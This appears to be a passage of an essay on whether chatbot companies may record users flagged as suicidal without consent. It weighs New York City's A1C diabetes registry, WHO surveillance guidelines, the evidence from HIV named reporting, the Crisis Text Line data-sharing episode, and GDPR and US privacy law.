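Opt-in check-ins respect people's wishes but miss nearly everyone in danger. Public health officials have faced the same problem for more than a century, and they have often collected data without consent. Many countries require doctors and laboratories to report patients with certain diseases by name. If that is acceptable, a chatbot operator might claim a similar right to keep a list of suicidal users. New York City's registry of blood sugar results is a good comparison because the city was trying to help people whose illness endangered nobody else.

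### What New York collected

The A1C test measures a person's average blood sugar over about four months. From January 2006, laboratories in New York City had to send every result to the health department with the patient's name, date of birth and address, and the name of whoever ordered the test. *Whose Business is Your Pancreas?* (Krent, Gingo and colleagues, 2008) reports that the city expected to receive results for 80% to 95% of its residents with diabetes.

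The department wanted to contact these people as well as count them. In *A Legal Perspective on Diabetes Surveillance*, Mello and Gostin (2009) call this the first time a government had required named reports of a chronic disease not caused by infection or an environmental toxin, and then shared the data with patients and doctors. The city began in the South Bronx, where about 12,000 adults had an A1C above 9%, a sign of poorly controlled diabetes.

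By 2009, the department was sending more than 1,000 doctors and other providers a quarterly list of their patients, grouped by A1C level. It also wrote to patients with levels above 9%, on their doctor's letterhead where possible, advising them to make an appointment. *Tracking Diabetes* (Chamany, Silver and colleagues, 2009), an account by people who ran the program, describes both practices.

After objections at a public hearing, the city let patients refuse contact. They could use a form, the NYC Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *New York City A1C Registry* (2013), to stop the letters, the phone calls and the department's reports to their doctors. They had to post it with their name, birth date and address, and send another if they moved. But they couldn't leave the registry. Bennett explains in *Troubled Interventions* (2013) that laboratories kept reporting their results, and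 that the department argued it could not plan workable solutions without complete information about diabetes in the city.

### What critics and defenders said

Critics objected that diabetes isn't contagious, so the usual reason for overriding consent didn't apply. Some predicted that patients would avoid being tested, and others feared that employers or insurers would obtain the results. Krent and colleagues describe a worker at a Wisconsin candy company who lost her job after asking where to throw away her insulin needles. The American Diabetes Association supported the goal of helping people manage the disease but wanted patients to consent first.

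Amy Fairchild, a historian of public health, defended the registry as "soft paternalism" because it offered help and forced nobody into treatment. Supporters also said asking for consent would leave too many people out of the count, especially those without a regular doctor.

That argument is a good reason for the count, but only a weak one for the letters. A health department needs nearly complete data to tell whether diabetes is getting worse in the Bronx, but a letter to one patient works just as well if her neighbor isn't on the list. New York recognized this when it let people refuse contact. It could have gone further and let them leave the registry altogether, as patients could in Vermont by calling a toll-free number. New York had cited Vermont's diabetes registry as its inspiration.

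New York might have lost very few people that way. MDedge's *New York City Stays Focused on Diabetes Care* reports that fewer than 20 patients refused the letters in the first three years. The city took this as a sign that privacy worries had faded, but some patients may not have known about the form for refusing letters, or may have seen little point in it because the city would keep their results anyway.

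The registry helped health educators find people they could support. For a randomized trial, they used it to recruit 941 adults whose A1C was above 7%. Everyone received printed advice, and half also got four to eight phone calls over a year. Among the 694 people who had a follow-up test, average A1C fell by 0.9 percentage points in the group that got calls and 0.5 points in the group that didn't. Both groups were in the registry, so the trial shows the value of the calls, not of compulsory reporting.

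### Would a chatbot company meet the same conditions?

The World Health Organization's *Guidelines on Ethical Issues in Public Health Surveillance* (WHO, 2017) was the first international framework for such decisions. Fairchild was its lead writer, and Ronald Bayer helped edit it. Fairchild, Bayer, James Colgrove and Daniel Wolfe had earlier written *Searching Eyes* (2007), a history of disease surveillance in the United States. It describes how patients often fought to keep their names off government lists, while workers poisoned on the job and families living near pollution fought to be counted because officials could ignore an illness that nobody had measured.

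Under the guidelines, officials don't need consent when they need complete data and have proper protections. WHO's *Annex 4. Ethical considerations in public health surveillance* says the guidelines are meant to help private organizations as well as governments. They give no simple test for when surveillance without consent is justified, but the case for it usually depends on five conditions.

**The public must actually benefit.** Doctors know that lowering a high A1C reduces the risk of blindness and kidney disease, and the blood test is reliable. A company scanning chats also has a good aim, but nobody has shown that its flags reduce suicides. WHO says that data must be good to be used ethically, and that how good they must be depends partly on whether officials will use them to intervene with individuals. A filter like Verily's, with about 12% of its flags correct, might be good enough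 for showing people a helpline number but not for putting their names on a list.

**The method must be no more intrusive than necessary.** The guidelines allow officials to collect names when they need them to avoid counting someone twice, follow a patient over time or trace an infection. A chatbot operator rarely has such a reason. It can show a banner without recording who saw it, and anonymous totals are enough for planning. Alerting a user's friend does require a name, but the user can agree to that in advance.

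**Someone lawful and accountable must be in charge.** New York's Board of Health published its proposal, held a hearing and voted, and anyone who objected could go to court or vote against the mayor. Even so, public input was rather limited, since the city received fewer than 50 comments and had not consulted the state medical society. A company can start scanning for a new kind of distress just by changing its software. California and New York State now require some operators to detect suicidal users and refer them to help, which gives that narrow task a legal basis, but neither law requires a register of those users.

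**The data must be kept safe and shared only with people who will use it to help.** Under the guidelines, officials should not normally give identifiable records to agencies likely to act against the people in them. New York limited access to patients, their medical providers and the parents of minors. But Krent and colleagues noted that the city's rules explicitly protected HIV records from subpoenas and had no similar provision for A1C results. A company's records of suicidal users are more exposed, because the company decides when to call the police and may have to hand over its files in a lawsuit.

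The guidelines impose a moral duty to use the data to improve people's health. New York began with three staff members and $950,000 a year for diabetes control, or about $79 for each of the 12,000 people with poorly controlled diabetes in the South Bronx alone. That might pay for letters and a few phone calls, but not for much treatment. It is still better than what the Raines' lawyers allege about OpenAI, whose software could flag hundreds of a teenager's messages without anyone stepping in.

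A system that shows a banner and deletes the flag comes close to meeting these conditions, though its benefit is still uncertain. A company that keeps a named list of suicidal users on its own initiative fails at least two of them, because it doesn't need the names for most of the help it offers, and nobody outside the company has authorized the list or can inspect it.

### What a company owes its users anyway

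A company might reply that it isn't claiming public authority. If a customer collapses in a shop, the owner should call an ambulance, even though no legislature has put her in charge of public health. Likewise, if a company invites people to confide in its chatbot and its software can detect that one of them wants to die, the company should not ignore it.

This reply is convincing within limits. It gives an operator a reason to train its chatbot to answer well, show a helpline and offer a way to reach a friend. In a rare case it might also justify acting without the user's permission, just as the shop owner may when her customer is unconscious. But her duty to help that customer doesn't entitle her to keep a file on every customer who has looked unwell.

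The public health argument doesn't justify an AI company collecting health data without consent. The guidelines say that people have an obligation to contribute to surveillance because it benefits their whole community, including them. New Yorkers may owe each other that contribution, but it is hard to see why someone using a chatbot for a tax return would owe the company a record of her mental health.

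Users can also leave, since nobody has to use a particular chatbot. This makes a company's scanning less coercive than a government's, but scanning can also drive away the people the company hopes to protect.

### Does surveillance keep people from seeking help?

The best evidence comes from HIV, because American states argued for years about whether to collect the names of people who tested positive. Many gay men feared that a list would cost them their jobs or homes. New York State had required reports of AIDS by name since 1983 but did not require them for HIV until 2000, according to *Novel Use of Surveillance Data to Detect HIV-Infected Persons*. In 2005, it extended the rule to all measurements of the amount of virus in a patient's blood.

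Surveys suggested that named reporting would deter many people from getting tested. In one published by Kegeles and colleagues in 1990, most clients of anonymous testing sites said they would not take the test if their names went to health officials. In Oregon, Fehrs and colleagues (1988) found that demand for tests rose by about half when clinics stopped requiring a name, and more than doubled among gay and bisexual men.

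But when states introduced named reporting, testing did not generally fall. Nakashima and colleagues (1998) compared tests at public clinics in six states in the year before and the year after the change. The total rose in four states and fell in two, where it had already been declining. The totals did not show some worrying changes. In Michigan, tests among people who injected drugs fell by about a third.

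One explanation is that many people didn't know about the rule. Hecht and colleagues (2000) surveyed about 2,400 people at high risk of HIV and found that fewer than a quarter could correctly state their state's policy. Most states also still offered anonymous tests, so people who feared being put on the list could often avoid it.

Chatbot users may react more strongly, because a warning such as "we may notify your contact" appears while they are typing. An HIV patient could also get treatment in return for being on the list, whereas a suicidal user may expect only a visit from the police. But people agree to privacy policies every day without reading them, so many may carry on as before.

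Nobody seems to have published an experiment on what people tell a chatbot when they know it can alert someone. Lucas and colleagues' comparison of computer-run and human-run interviews comes closest, but it didn't include an alert system. A chatbot operator could test this by randomly showing volunteers different descriptions of its safety system and comparing how many later mention suicidal thoughts.

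Suppose 1,500 suicidal users confide in a chatbot, its replies alone help 10% of them (150 people), and alerting someone helps another 5%, bringing the total to 225. If the alerts led a third of the 1,500 to keep quiet, only 1,000 would still confide, and the replies and alerts together would help 150 of them. That is no more than the replies alone would have helped without alerts, even before counting the harm done by mistaken alerts.

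### Crisis Text Line and the customer service company

People may also stop confiding because they don't trust what will happen to their words later. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. It founded a company called Loris.ai to make customer service software, and shared data from crisis conversations with the company. Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022.

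Loris had promised Crisis Text Line part of its revenue. The charity also owned a stake in the company, and the same person had run both for at least a year and a half, according to Silicon Republic's summary of the investigation. Crisis Text Line said in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* that it had removed all identifying information from the data and that Loris was the only for-profit partner to receive data.

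EPIC, a US privacy group, had supported Crisis Text Line's work with academic researchers, but argued that commercial use of the messages was unethical even if they were carefully anonymized. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asked readers whether they would keep texting if they received a message explaining the arrangement in the middle of a crisis. That is a fair question, though neither EPIC nor WIRED gives figures on how many people stopped.

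Crisis Text Line ended the sharing within days. It said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had listened to its community's concerns. Trujillo (2025), writing for the charity, says it cut all ties with Loris in 2022, required the company to return or delete the data, and made no money from the arrangement.

The people who approved the data-sharing relationship don't seem to have been careless about privacy. One of them, danah boyd, was a well-known researcher on technology and society and a founding member of the charity's board. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022) writes that she would have been outraged too if she had known only what the public had heard. She later said, "I was wrong when I agreed to this relationship," according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. The board agreed partly because of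 money. The charity's income was only $2.6 million in 2017, and the board worried about how it would survive, according to Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users*.

If a board with that expertise could persuade itself that this was acceptable, a chatbot company short of money could too. A record of who was lonely or desperate would be valuable for advertising, or for identifying users who would pay to keep a companion chatbot. Removing the names wouldn't be enough, because people texted the charity to get help, not to improve a company's customer service. An operator could promise to use its distress flags only to help the user and test the detector, and put that promise in its contract with users so that a new owner couldn't drop it without telling them.

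### European law on health data inferred from text

European law makes some of these choices for the operator. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data about physical or mental health, and the EU's highest court has interpreted the categories of sensitive data broadly. In 2022 it ruled that the name of an official's partner could count as sensitive data because it might reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that an order for non-prescription medicine from an online pharmacy was health data, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else.

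A classifier's score would therefore probably count as health data even when it was wrong. If software gives a novelist a score of 0.7 for suicide risk, it has recorded a guess about her mental health, and the law doesn't require certainty.

The GDPR prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception is explicit consent, which requires the user to specifically agree, not just keep chatting. Another covers saving a life, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and someone typing to a chatbot usually can. The exceptions for public health and other important public interests depend on EU or national law, so a company can't invoke them just because it believes its scanning benefits society. Given these limits, Facebook's decision to leave the EU out of its suicide detection launch makes sense.

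The law is less clear about the chatbot itself. When a user writes, "I've been depressed since March," the operator has to process health data just to reply. The operator might argue that recognizing a crisis is part of answering responsibly. That argument is much stronger for a score that triggers a banner and is then deleted than for one that the operator saves and shows to a reviewer, because saving it serves a separate purpose the user never asked for.

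### US law when no clinician is involved

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, mainly covers health plans, health care providers and the companies that work for them, though Americans often assume it protects anything they say about their health. The law lets these organizations report patients to a public health authority without consent, which is how New York could collect A1C results. A chatbot company acting for itself is usually neither a health care provider nor a public health authority, so the same statement can have very different protection when made to a chatbot than when made to a doctor.

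| Who receives the words "I want to die" | Does HIPAA apply? | What else limits the use of the message |
|---|---|---|
| A psychiatrist who bills insurers | Yes | State confidentiality laws and professional rules |
| A chatbot that a company runs for a hospital | Usually | The company's contract with the hospital |
| A general chatbot or wellness app | Usually not | Consumer protection law and some state privacy laws |
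| A charity's text line | Often not | The charity's own promises and some state laws |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' information with Facebook and other advertisers despite promising to keep it private. The FTC can bring such cases most easily when a company has broken a promise, so a company that promises little faces less risk. The FTC also generally has no power over charities.

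Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, comes closer to the European approach. It covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs the user's consent to collect such information unless it is necessary for a product or service the user requested. Users can also ask the company to delete it, and they can sue over violations.

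A court might well accept that checking for danger is a necessary part of a therapy chatbot such as Ash. That is harder to argue for an assistant someone opened to write a cover letter, and harder still if the company keeps the result of the check after the conversation ends.
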